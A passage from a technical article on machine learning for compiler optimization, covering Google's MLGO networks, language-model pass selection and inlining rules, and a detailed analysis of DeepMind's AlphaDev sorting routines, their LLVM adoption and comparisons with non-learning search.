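The best result took about 60 times as much computation as the first and was one percentage point better. But Google has to train the network only once, and running it adds only about 1% to compile time. The network also worked on programs it had not trained on. Four months later, after both the compiler and the programs had changed, it still beat -Oz, though sometimes by a smaller margin.

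A bad inlining decision by MLGO's network can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect, because LLVM's existing code determines which calls it can legally inline and does the copying. The network stays fixed after training, so the compiler gives the same output every time it compiles the same code.

### What Google deployed

Google first used the inlining network in Fuchsia, an operating system for devices such as smart displays. Qian and Trofin (2022) report in *MLGO* that the network made Fuchsia's compiled C++ files 6.3% smaller, and they give reductions of 3 to 7% for other software. Google also adopted the network in 2022 for Chrome on Android and for cloud software that must fit in a fixed-size disk partition, according to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*.

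A second network helps assign registers. When a program needs more values at once than the processor has registers, the compiler has to move some to memory and load them back later. The network replaces LLVM's usual rule for choosing which value to remove from its register. Its training reward was based on how much extra loading and storing the code needed, which the compiler can estimate without running the program.

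The register network let a set of large data-centre applications handle 0.3 to 1.5% more queries per second. Google uses it for Search and Bigtable, its large-scale database. For a service that runs on 100,000 servers, a 1% gain equals the capacity of about 1,000 machines. Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, also mention size savings of up to 20%, far above the usual range.

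LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation still lists only two uses, register allocation and inlining for size. Both are optional, so most people who compile with Clang don't benefit from them.

### Why the gains are smaller than for single kernels

ATLAS's large speedups were measured against untuned Fortran, whereas Google's compiler networks gained a few percent over rules that engineers had been improving for years. Amdahl's law also limits the gains from general-purpose compilers more, because large programs spread their running time over many functions.

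The best compiler flags also depend on the program and can change when its developers edit the code. Flags that suit an image filter may slow down a database. A library developer can tune one multiplication routine and thousands of programs will benefit, but a thousand trial compilations are hard to justify for a program that few people run.

Small gains are also hard to measure. Suppose that repeated timings of the same program have a standard deviation of 1%, and that a new rule makes it 0.5% faster. Each version would need about 32 runs for the difference to be twice its standard error. In a search that compares thousands of rules, timing each one this way would take too long. Trofin and colleagues therefore started with code size, which can be measured without repeated runs.

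Programmers won't accept a compiler that is sometimes wrong. A faulty compiler can break any program, often in ways that are hard to trace, whereas a faulty kernel affects only the programs that call it. Fursin and colleagues found that even some combinations of existing flags made GCC crash or produce programs with wrong output, so they compared every result with a reference. MLGO avoids this problem by choosing only among legal options, so it can't produce a new optimization. Compilers do gain some new rewrites from superoptimizers such as Souper, but only after people or a solver have checked them.

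### Language models in the compiler

CompilerGym, which Chris Cummins and colleagues published in 2022, made it easier to train systems to order compiler passes. It presents a real compiler as a game in which the learning system picks a pass, the compiler applies it, and the system is scored on how much the code improved.

Language models can also choose passes. In 2023, Cummins and colleagues at Meta trained one with seven billion parameters to read a program and list the passes to run. Its choices reduced the number of instructions by 3.0% compared with -Oz, without any trial compilations. The compiler still changed the code, so a poor list could reduce performance but was unlikely to break the program.

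In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a new inlining rule in C++. Their system uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind tool that keeps the best programs a language model has written and asks it for variations. The model writes the logic but leaves the thresholds for an ordinary autotuner to set. With this division of labour, the share of unusable candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

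Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything and produced one that made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. Across more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network Google was using. That difference is small, and the network was about two years old. Magellan's main advantage is that engineers can read and edit its rule, which has 143 lines. LLVM's rule has 2,115 lines, but it also has to produce fast code.

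Speed was much harder to improve. Chen and colleagues tested how fast Clang ran after Magellan had compiled it with a new inlining rule. The baseline was strong because it already used data on which parts of Clang run most often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a rule that left Clang 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM's rule after about a week. When it started from the older model's best rule instead, it found one that made Clang 0.61% faster than LLVM's did. The search had tuned the rule for Clang, so the gain on other programs could be smaller.

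Other systems let a language model rewrite the code directly, which offers more freedom but makes correctness harder to ensure. *CompileRover* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) reports 22 to 38% less execution overhead in code from compilers for virtual machines. It accepts a rewrite if a weighted score for matching registers, jumps and instructions reaches 0.7 out of 1. A program could pass that test and still give wrong answers, so these gains are not comparable with those of a compiler that preserves the program's meaning.

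In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) trained a language model to imitate Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer that delays calculating a function's input until the function needs it. This saves time if the function often doesn't use the input, but otherwise the extra bookkeeping slows the program down. Alive2, the equivalence checker that Liao and colleagues also used, checks each rewrite for correctness, and the model tries again if the check fails. Of LLVM's standard test programs, 19 needed corrections, and all of them passed within nine attempts.

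The team found no rewrites that changed a program's meaning, but most of the code was slower than Wyvern's. The average running time was 97% higher, and only 9.8% of the programs ran faster. The model made fewer rewrites than Wyvern did, and its code used more loads and stores. The code was 2.5% faster than code from the same language model before this training.

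## How did AlphaDev find its sorting programs?

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev builds programs from individual processor instructions, as superoptimizers do, so it can produce incorrect programs, unlike Google's inlining network. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it mainly to write routines that sort three, four or five numbers. They trained AlphaDev with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results.

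### Why libraries have routines for three numbers

Sorting libraries often use quicksort, which picks one number from the list, puts the smaller numbers on one side and the larger ones on the other, then does the same with each side. The pieces soon become so small that a simpler method is faster. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) report that libraries typically switch methods once a piece has no more than four or eight numbers. The usual choice is insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and moves it left past any larger ones. Speeding up one of these small sorts saves almost no time, but Marianczuk (2019) points out in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* that a large sort runs so many of them that they take up a substantial part of its time.

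Insertion sort branches after each comparison to either keep moving the number or stop, and the processor mispredicts about half of these branches when the numbers are random.

A sorting network avoids the problem by making the same comparisons in the same order, whatever the numbers are. It consists of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two fixed positions in the list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network for three numbers can compare the second and third positions, then the first and third, then the first and second. Starting from 7, 9, 4, the first comparator gives 7, 4, 9, the second changes nothing, and the third gives 4, 7, 9. The smallest possible networks for three, four and five numbers have three, five and nine comparators respectively.

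A sorting network fixes the order of comparisons in advance, but whether each swap happens depends on the data. Codish and colleagues found that a network was no faster than insertion sort if the program used a jump to decide whether to swap. They replaced the jump with conditional moves, instructions that copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. Each comparator then takes four instructions. The first saves a copy of one number, the second compares the two numbers, and the last two are conditional moves that put the smaller and larger numbers in their places. Without the jumps, the networks were more than three times as fast as insertion sort on short lists.

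The gain was smaller in a complete quicksort of 10,000 numbers. Branchless networks cut the running time by 7 to 23%, depending on when quicksort switched to them, while insertion sort cut it by 2 to 12%. Marianczuk also found networks at least 25% faster than insertion sort on lists of 2 to 16 items, but much of that advantage disappeared inside quicksort because the networks' longer code took up more of the instruction cache. On machines with a larger instruction cache, the networks sped up quicksort by 6.4%.

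The four-instruction comparator also gives the length of a complete routine. To sort *n* numbers with *c* comparators, a program has to load each number from memory, run the comparators and store each number again:

$$\text{length} = 2n + 4c$$

The human-written programs that AlphaDev had to beat were therefore 6 + 12 = 18 instructions long for three numbers, 8 + 20 = 28 for four and 10 + 36 = 46 for five.

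### Programming as a game

Mankowitz and colleagues treated writing a program as a single-player game. The game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. The player chooses from a small part of the x86 instruction set, mainly copies, comparisons, conditional moves and jumps.

Before each move, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running that program on a set of test inputs. After the move, the game runs the longer program and calculates a reward. The reward depends on how the outputs compare with the correct ones and on the program's speed, which the game can either measure or estimate by penalizing each extra instruction. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and AlphaDev wins if the program is correct and fast enough.

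DeepMind compares the number of possible games to the numbers for chess (10¹²⁰) and Go (10⁷⁰⁰). The smallest task, sorting three numbers, has far fewer possibilities. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10³² programs for it with fewer than 17 instructions, which is what 100 choices at each of 16 positions would give. That is still far too many to try one by one without shortcuts, and a single wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program.

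Some rules reduce AlphaDev's choices. It may not compare two memory locations, because the processor has no instruction for that. It may not read a register that holds nothing yet, or make two comparisons in a row, since the second would erase the result of the first. It must also start using registers in a fixed order, so that it doesn't explore copies of the same program that differ only in register names.

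### Testing every possible order

Sorting is easier to check than the routines STOKE worked on, which needed a theorem prover. A program that only copies and compares numbers treats 10, 20, 30 the same way as 1, 2, 3, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers can come in 13 orders: six with no ties, six with two equal numbers and one with all three equal. Testing that the program sorts all 13 correctly therefore proves that it sorts any three numbers correctly. DeepMind released exhaustive tests along with its sorting routines.

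The number of possible orders grows quickly with the length of the list, and AlphaDev has to run its tests after every move, so Mankowitz and colleagues looked for a shortcut for lists of six to eight numbers. According to the zero-one principle, an ordinary sorting network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will also sort every other list.

| Numbers to sort | Orders, including ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
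|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

But AlphaDev's programs aren't always ordinary networks, because a conditional move can involve different values from the comparison before it. The team found a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the principle still holds if the conditional moves meet an extra requirement, which the game can check using only zeros and ones. For the longer lists, AlphaDev searched only programs that met this requirement. This made the tests practical, but it may have excluded some shorter programs.

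### A search guided by predictions

AlphaDev is based on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play chess, shogi and Go. Both combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that ProTuner uses to choose Halide schedules. AlphaDev uses its network to predict how well a partial program will turn out, whereas ProTuner completes each candidate many times.

The network predicts a policy, which gives each possible next instruction a probability, and a value, which estimates the total reward AlphaDev can expect from the current position. Before adding each instruction, AlphaDev searches through possible continuations of the program. The search mostly follows the policy at first, but shifts towards continuations with a high predicted value as it gathers results. AlphaDev then picks an instruction at random, in proportion to how often the search tried it. For example,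 if the search tried a comparison in 60 of 100 attempts, AlphaDev has a 60% chance of adding it.

Training adjusts the policy to match these proportions. The next search therefore starts with better guesses and spends less time on instructions that looked unpromising in earlier searches.

The network has two parts for reading the game. One is a six-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, though small by their standards. It takes in the program one instruction at a time. The other part takes in the contents of the registers and memory. Having both helps because two programs that look different can leave the same values in the registers, while changing one word of a program can completely change what it does.

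AlphaDev also predicts correctness and speed separately. Mankowitz and colleagues report that this worked much better than predicting a single value when the goal was measured speed. Because the search could use the predicted speed, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. It explored at most 12 million programs in a task, so if both figures describe the same run, it timed fewer than 240.

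The differences in speed were small, so each timing had to be reliable. The team took 1,000 measurements of a program, spread over ten machines, and each measurement covered 10,000 random inputs. They used the fifth percentile, meaning that only 5% of the measurements were faster, because interference from other programs slows a routine but hardly ever speeds it up. For the final comparisons, they used 100 machines.

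Training used up to 16 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks. Up to 512 copies of AlphaDev played the game on newer TPU v4 chips to generate training data. The slowest task took two days. If 512 copies ran throughout, each on its own chip, they used about 24,600 chip-hours, far more computation than STOKE's hour on 40 dual-core machines.

### The swap move

For lists of a fixed length, AlphaDev aimed for the shortest correct program:

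| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 instructions | 18 instructions |
| 4 | 28 instructions | 28 instructions |
| 5 | 42 instructions | 46 instructions |

The instruction that AlphaDev saved on three numbers comes from what DeepMind calls the swap move. Call the numbers A, B and C. The first comparator puts B and C in order, so from then on B ≤ C. The other two comparators produce

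$$\text{first} = \min(A,B,C), \quad \text{second} = \max(\min(A,C),B), \quad \text{third} = \max(A,C)$$

Since B is never larger than C, the smallest of the three must be A or B. The program can therefore compute min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C).

The assembly code shows why this saves an instruction. After the second comparator, one register holds min(A, C) and another still holds A. The usual program copies min(A, C) over A and compares it with B. If min(A, C) is at least as large as B, a conditional move then replaces the copy with B. AlphaDev's program leaves out the copying and keeps A in the register. With B = 2 and C = 7, the register for the first output contains:

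| | A = 1 | A = 5 | A = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual program, before the conditional move | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| AlphaDev's program, before the conditional move | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Both programs, after the conditional move | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two programs differ only when A is larger than C. In that case min(A, C) is C, which is at least as large as B, so the conditional move overwrites the register anyway.

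DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* by Mankowitz and Michi (2023), likens this to "move 37", a surprising move that helped its AlphaGo system beat a champion at Go. The comparison is generous, since AlphaDev only removed one redundant copy, but the usual way of studying sorting networks would not have found this saving. Researchers had worked out the smallest number of comparators. AlphaDev's program still makes all three comparisons but saves an instruction inside one of them, which doesn't change the number of comparators.

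The code printed in the Nature paper is easy to misread because it covers only the last two comparators. It works only if the second and third numbers are already sorted, so given 1, 3, 2, it returns them unchanged. Justine Tunney (2023) worked this out in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* and published the complete routine with the unnecessary copy marked. AlphaDev wrote each program from scratch, though Tunney describes it as deleting instructions at random to see whether the program breaks, which would be one way to find the swap move.

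Tunney also translated the routines into C. The routine for five numbers uses the shortened step three times, which reduces it from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev found several programs of about this length, the best one instruction shorter. The routine for four numbers uses only ordinary comparators, and AlphaDev didn't shorten it. The saving also depends on the processor. Tunney's version for ARM processors, the type in most phones, sorts three numbers in 13 instructions. ARM's conditional instructions can write their result to a new register, so the program doesn't need to copy values first.

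A second shortcut, the copy move, appears in a program for eight numbers. Part of the usual network computes max(B, min(A, C, D)), but earlier comparisons guarantee that D is at least min(A, C). D therefore can't change the minimum, so max(B, min(A, C)) gives the same answer with one fewer instruction.

A modified version of AlphaDev shortened the program for sorting six numbers by three instructions, the one for seven by two and the one for eight by one. It used a different neural network to read the program and a learned model to predict what instructions would do. It also had correct but longer programs to learn from, whereas the original AlphaDev started from nothing. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) added AlphaDev's routines for six to eight numbers to merge sort, which sorts pieces of a list and merges them. Merge sort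 then ran 2.4 times as fast on lists of 25,000 numbers that were already in order. Most of that gain probably came from using any fast routine for short pieces, since ordinary sorting networks are only a few instructions longer than AlphaDev's.

### Is 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues also checked by brute force whether a program with fewer than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. The search took more than three days, even with shortcuts, and found none. The same check is infeasible for four numbers.

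Cassio Neri soon published two shorter programs. One, from *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023), has 14 instructions because it loops instead of repeating code. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes all three comparisons first, packs the results into one number, and uses that number to look up each value's position in a small table.

The claim that 17 instructions is the minimum can therefore hold only for branchless programs built from AlphaDev's limited set of instructions. Massalin's result for multiplying by 625 has a similar limit. Neri's 15-instruction program has to read from the table three times, so it may not be faster.

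### When shorter code is not faster

Length was a reasonable guide to speed for these routines because a branchless program runs every instruction exactly once. When Mankowitz and colleagues timed correct sorting programs of various lengths, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98 for lists of three to seven numbers.

The programs in this test differed in length by several instructions, so the result doesn't show that removing just one always helps. A modern processor can run independent instructions at the same time, so an extra copy instruction may add no time. Neri wrote a plain C++ routine that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions, and it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17. Some of that gap may exist because AlphaDev's code was inserted as a fixed block of assembly, which the compiler could not adapt to the code around it.

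Program length became a poor guide to speed once programs had branches. DeepMind also had AlphaDev write variable sorts, which accept any list up to a maximum length. For these, the correlation between program length and running time was 0.65 with up to three numbers, −0.02 with up to four and −0.68 with up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. A program with branches runs only some of its instructions on each list, and a mispredicted jump can take longer than several extra instructions. Sharing code between list lengths makes a program shorter, but it can require more jumps.

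AlphaDev therefore trained on these tasks twice, once to minimize program length and once to minimize measured running time. The human benchmark checks the length of the list and then runs a separate sorting network for that length.

| Longest list | Length, AlphaDev | Length, human | Time, AlphaDev | Time, human | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 | 5.3% |
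| 5 | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 | 5.8% |

The lengths and times come from separate training runs, so they don't necessarily describe the same programs. AlphaDev cut the length by 36 to 45% in one set of runs, but it cut the time by only 4 to 6% in the other. The times appear to be clock cycles for 10,000 lists. If so, AlphaDev saved one to two cycles per list. The time differences are well outside the measurement error.

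For lists of up to four numbers, AlphaDev found a different method. If the list has more than two numbers, the program immediately sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine then inserts it in its place among the sorted three. The program therefore needs only one copy of the three-number sort to handle lists of three and four, and the last step is simpler than a full sort of four numbers.

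For a problem from a programming contest, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions and the human one had 13, but AlphaDev's took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. A reward for shorter code would not have favored AlphaDev's program.

### A faster decoder

AlphaDev's largest speedup was on a different task. Protocol Buffers is Google's format for storing data and sending it between programs. It saves space by using fewer bytes for small numbers. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one marker bit, which is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300, for example, takes two bytes:

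$$10101100 \quad 00000010$$

To decode it, a program removes the marker bit at the front of each byte, which leaves 0101100 and 0000010. The format puts the last part of the number first, so the program swaps the two groups and gets 00000100101100, which is 300 in binary.

The existing open-source decoder uses branches to decide whether to read another byte. AlphaDev wrote a branchless version with 27 instructions instead of 31. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast at decoding single numbers.

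Part of the saving came from a new way to handle the marker bit. Normally one instruction tests the bit and another sets it to zero. AlphaDev's program does both by adding a negative number. The first byte of 300 is 172 when read as an ordinary number, and adding −128 gives 44, the same byte without its marker. The addition also sets a processor flag if the marker was 1, and later instructions use that flag. For the second byte, the program adds −16,384 because the marker is then seven places further to the left.

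The evidence that the decoder is correct is weaker than the evidence for the sorting routines. A decoder works with the actual bits of a number, so testing a few orderings doesn't cover every input the way it does for sorting. Mankowitz and colleagues tested it on 80 inputs that covered common uses. A decoder for such a widely used format would need a proof or much broader testing. The threefold gain may vary with the data, since the branching decoder should run faster when most numbers have the same length and the processor can predict its jumps.

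DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that tells a program where to find the matching data. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev's hash function was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. Mankowitz and Michi also acknowledge that working with individual instructions becomes harder as programs grow, and in 2023 they were exploring whether AlphaDev could improve C++ code directly.

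## What did AlphaDev change in LLVM, and did it need reinforcement learning?

AlphaDev's routines replaced the code that libc++, LLVM's C++ library, used to sort three, four or five numbers. On lists of those lengths, the new code ran about two to five times as fast. On the longest lists tested, it changed the running time by less than 3%. Most of the gain came from removing branches, which programmers already knew how to do by hand. A later search that used no learning found equally short programs for three and four numbers within seconds.

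### From assembly code to C++

libc++ has to run on many kinds of processor, so it could not use AlphaDev's x86 instructions as they were. Mankowitz and colleagues worked out what the programs did and rewrote them in C++. For five numbers they started from a program with 43 instructions, because it led to more efficient C++ than the one with 42.

Marco Gelmi, a member of the team, sent the code to LLVM on 24 January 2022, more than 16 months before the Nature paper came out. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) wrote that reinforcement learning had generated the functions and proposed that they replace the existing ones for sorting whole numbers. LLVM's record of the change lists Louis Dionne and Nikolas Klauser among the reviewers. When Klauser (2022) added the patch to the library on 8 April, it had grown to almost five times its original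 size and also changed the library's benchmark program and two test files. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, nobody had changed these small sorting routines in over a decade.

The C++ code has two building blocks. One puts two numbers in order without branching. The other sorts *x*, *y* and *z* when *y* and *z* are already in order, and it contains AlphaDev's swap move. The move is a single line that uses *x* where an ordinary sorting network would use the smaller of *x* and *z*.

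The routines for three and five numbers combine both blocks. The routine for four numbers uses only the first block, so it is an ordinary sorting network. The compiler still chooses the final instructions, and it may use more of them than AlphaDev did.

LLVM's current sorting code uses these routines only for built-in number types in ascending or descending order. It uses the older routines, which have branches, for text, records and any sort that uses a programmer's own comparison function.

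### Large gains on short lists

The supplement to the Nature paper compares the library's speed before and after the change. These are some of the results on Intel's Skylake processor, in nanoseconds per number. Floats are fractional numbers.

| Length of list | 32-bit integers, before | After | Change | Floats, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 2.18 | −55% | 5.28 | 2.07 | −61% |
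| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | −64% | 5.88 | 1.81 | −69% |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | −71% | 7.22 | 2.09 | −71% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | −9.1% | 11.0 | 11.3 | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | −2.8% | 36.0 | 36.2 | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | −1.0% | 67.6 | 68.4 | +1.2% |

The times must be per number, although Mankowitz and colleagues don't say so, because no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. The time to sort five integers therefore fell from about 34 nanoseconds to 10, and the time to sort 262,144 integers fell from 16.1 milliseconds to 15.9.

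The saving on integers is about one nanosecond per number for every length tested from 16 to 16,384. Quicksort splits a longer list more times, so the total time per number rises, but each number ends up in a short piece only once. Many numbers never reach AlphaDev's routines in that final step, because the current library uses insertion sort for pieces of 6 to 23 numbers. The library also uses the three-number routine to choose the value it splits a list around, but that takes little time when the list is long.

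Other processors gave similar results. On lists of 262,144 numbers, the largest improvement was 2.8%, for 64-bit integers on AMD's Zen 2. For 32-bit integers on the same processor, the difference was not statistically significant. The Nature paper's figure of roughly 1.7% for long lists matches the result for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor.

Even the statistically significant differences may not all come from AlphaDev's routines. A list of one number needs no sorting, so the routines aren't used. Yet for 32-bit integers, the new library appeared 7% faster than the old one on such lists on Skylake, and 4% slower on ARM. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to noise, which could also explain some of the small differences on long lists, including the slowdown for floats.

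The routines also don't help every sorting program. When Justine Tunney added them to a simple quicksort that already used insertion sort for pieces of up to 32 numbers, its speed fell from 275 to 255 megabytes a second. On the same computer, a Google library that builds sorting networks from vector instructions sorted 1,155 megabytes a second.

### What was the saved instruction worth?

The library's old routines had branches, so these tests measured the effects of removing branches and saving instructions together. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move. AlphaDev saved no instructions in the four-number routine, so that routine's speedup reflects the branchless code alone. Its time for 32-bit integers on Skylake fell by 64%. The times for three and five numbers, where AlphaDev did save instructions, fell by 55% and 71%, so there is no clear sign that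 saving instructions added to the gain.

Ullrich and Hack (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*. They timed routines on random lists of three numbers, then timed the same routines inside a quicksort of lists of up to 20,000 numbers. Each time below is for a whole set of lists.

| Three-number routine | On its own (milliseconds) | Inside quicksort (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
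| Standard library's sort function | 29.0 | 810 |
| Hand-written, with branches | 27.7 | 829 |
| Hand-written, branchless | 6.6 | 778 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 |
| Fastest from Ullrich and Hack's search | 5.8 | 759 |

The hand-written branchless routine is plain code that swaps values through local variables. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and was slightly faster on its own and inside quicksort. In merge sort, AlphaDev's routine beat another hand-written branchless one by 0.3%. For four numbers, AlphaDev's routine took 10.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.2 for the hand-written one. Almost all of the fourfold speedup over branching code therefore came from removing the branches.

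The instruction AlphaDev removed copies a value from one register to another. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor can do this by changing its record of where each value is, without using an arithmetic unit. The instruction still takes up space in the instruction cache and has to be decoded, so removing it saves only a little.

Programs of the same length can also differ a lot in speed. Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 programs that sort three numbers and are as short as AlphaDev's, and they timed them all. The slowest took 10.9 milliseconds, almost twice as long as the fastest, and AlphaDev's ranked 1,494th among all the routines they tested. Choosing a fast program from among the shortest ones saved more time than removing the instruction did.

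Sorting was also faster with vector instructions that find the smaller or larger of two numbers directly, because a comparator then takes three instructions instead of four. Ordinary sorting networks written with these vector instructions took 5.3 milliseconds for three numbers, 8.1 for four and 12.2 for five. The best programs Ullrich and Hack's search found using AlphaDev's kinds of instruction took 5.8, 9.5 and 14.8. AlphaDev could not have found the faster networks, because its search space didn't include these vector instructions.

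### Switched off by mistake

Another change to the same sorting function had a larger effect on long lists. On 30 March 2022, nine days before LLVM accepted AlphaDev's routines, the developer nilayvaish (2022) submitted *Modify std::sort*, which changed how the library splits lists of numbers. The new code compares 64 numbers at a time with a chosen value, stores each result as a single bit, and uses the bits to decide which numbers to swap. This avoids a hard-to-predict branch for every number. nilayvaish reported up to 50% better performance. The patch could speed up sorting more than AlphaDev's routines because quicksort splits a long list many times, and each round of splitting involves nearly every number.

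Danila Kutenin, a Google engineer who helped develop the new sorting function, later reported an improvement of 10 to 15% across Google's machines when the company first used branchless splitting. This was less than small benchmarks had suggested. Kutenin (2024) gave the figure in the discussion of another patch, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*.

But from February 2023, libc++ no longer used it. The library tests whether a comparison is simple enough for branchless code, and after a change to the library, comparisons reached this test in a form it didn't recognize. Kutenin explained the mistake in October 2024, after Google's developers had missed it for more than a year.

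The mistake probably switched off AlphaDev's routines as well. *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"* (Klauser, 2024) shows the old code, which used the same test to choose the small sorting routines when it sorted ordinary arrays of numbers into ascending order. If it had done so since February 2023, libc++'s newest code was not using AlphaDev's routines for the most common kind of sort when the Nature paper came out that June.

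The problem emerged after Klauser (2024) simplified the sorting function and replaced the faulty test on 27 August 2024. Three weeks later, Di Bella (2024) reported that sorting collections of 300 elements or fewer had become about 20% slower. Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at 5 to 25%, depending on the platform. Collections of more than 5,000 elements sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but the affected software sorted shorter ones. Dionne (2024) suggested withdrawing the change and splitting it into parts to find the cause. According to LLVM's change log, Dionne withdrew it on 20 September.

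Kutenin then argued for restoring the revision. The slowdown was real for short lists of floats, which are slightly harder to move without branches, but not for lists of under 100 integers. Klauser did so on 30 October, because the revision also repaired the earlier loss of speed on large inputs. LLVM's current code still contains AlphaDev's routines for three and five numbers and the ordinary network for four.

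### Random search with the same resources

Mankowitz and colleagues also built AlphaDev-S to test how well a search could do without AlphaDev's neural network. It makes random edits, as STOKE does, but penalizes a program's length instead of its estimated running time. It used the same set of instructions as AlphaDev and had at least as much time and computing power.

AlphaDev-S failed to find the shortest programs for sorting three, four or five numbers when it started from an empty program. When it started from an ordinary sorting network, it matched AlphaDev at all three sizes with less computation. Starting from a network is a large advantage, but an engineer improving a library would usually have it, since sorting networks for short lists are well known.

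AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for AlphaDev-S. It didn't necessarily use less compute, because it runs a neural network and searches ahead before adding each instruction, whereas AlphaDev-S only has to edit and test a short program.

AlphaDev did have a clear advantage on variable sorts, where a program's length is a poor guide to its speed. Timing every edited program would have made AlphaDev-S far too slow, so it minimized length, and the team timed its correct programs afterwards. AlphaDev could use predicted running times during the search. It found faster programs on all three variable-sort tasks, even when AlphaDev-S started from a nearly optimal program. But the LLVM patch didn't include any of the variable sorts.

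Mankowitz and colleagues think that random edits keep AlphaDev-S too close to its starting point. They plotted the programs each system tried, placing similar programs near each other. AlphaDev-S's programs formed a dense cluster around the start, while AlphaDev's were more spread out. The plot is weak evidence for their explanation, because such plots can distort the distances between programs.

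Ullrich and Hack found that STOKE itself could not write a correct program from scratch for sorting three numbers, even when its tests covered every possible order. When it started from a working program, it still failed to reach the minimum length. They report that AlphaDev-S reached that length in 0.4 seconds, so adapting the search to sorting made a large difference.

### A systematic search on one computer

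Ullrich and Hack returned to systematic search, the approach Massalin had used in 1987. They left out the instructions that load and store the numbers, since every program needs them. That left four kinds of instruction: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. With *n* numbers, *m* spare registers and ℓ instructions, the number of possible programs is

$$\left(4\,(n+m)^2\right)^{\ell}$$

For three numbers, one spare register and 11 instructions, this gives 64¹¹, or about 10²⁰, possible programs. Mankowitz and colleagues estimated 10³² for the full task, so leaving out the loads and stores already made the search space much smaller.

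The search builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each unfinished program on every order of the inputs. If two programs leave the same values in the registers in every case, it keeps only one. It also drops a program that has overwritten its last copy of a number, or that can't finish within the length limit.

To decide which programs to extend first, the search counts how many different arrangements of the numbers are still possible. Suppose the remaining arrangements are 123, 132, 213 and 231. Sorting the last two positions turns them into 123, 123, 213 and 213, leaving two different arrangements instead of four. In its fastest version, the search drops any program that leaves more arrangements than the best program one instruction shorter. This rule can discard good programs. For three numbers, it kept only 222 of the 5,602 shortest ones, but finding one is enough.

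Ullrich and Hack compared the time each method took to find its programs:

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic search, ordinary computer | 97 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev-S, starting from a correct program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 5.8 hours |
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

The systematic search was roughly 95 to 3,700 times as fast as AlphaDev, which also ran on hundreds of specialized chips. For sorting five numbers, though, Ullrich and Hack report a program length of about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, which is one more than AlphaDev's shortest program. Their best five-number program still ran faster than AlphaDev's, taking 14.8 milliseconds compared with 16.2.

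The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaDev because Ullrich and Hack already knew its results and designed their shortcuts for sorting alone. AlphaDev also relied on some hand-written rules, but its general method worked on other tasks, such as decoding numbers.

More general methods without learning did poorly. One constraint solver took 232 seconds to find a three-number program. Adding rules to avoid consecutive comparisons and treat mirror-image comparisons as the same cut this to 0.9 seconds. But none of the existing methods that had solved the three-number task, including this solver, could find a correct four-number program, even with a week on a larger cluster. Reinforcement learning was therefore not necessary for the routines in LLVM, but the methods that succeeded without it needed either a good starting program or detailed knowledge of sorting.

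### Is AlphaDev's program the shortest?

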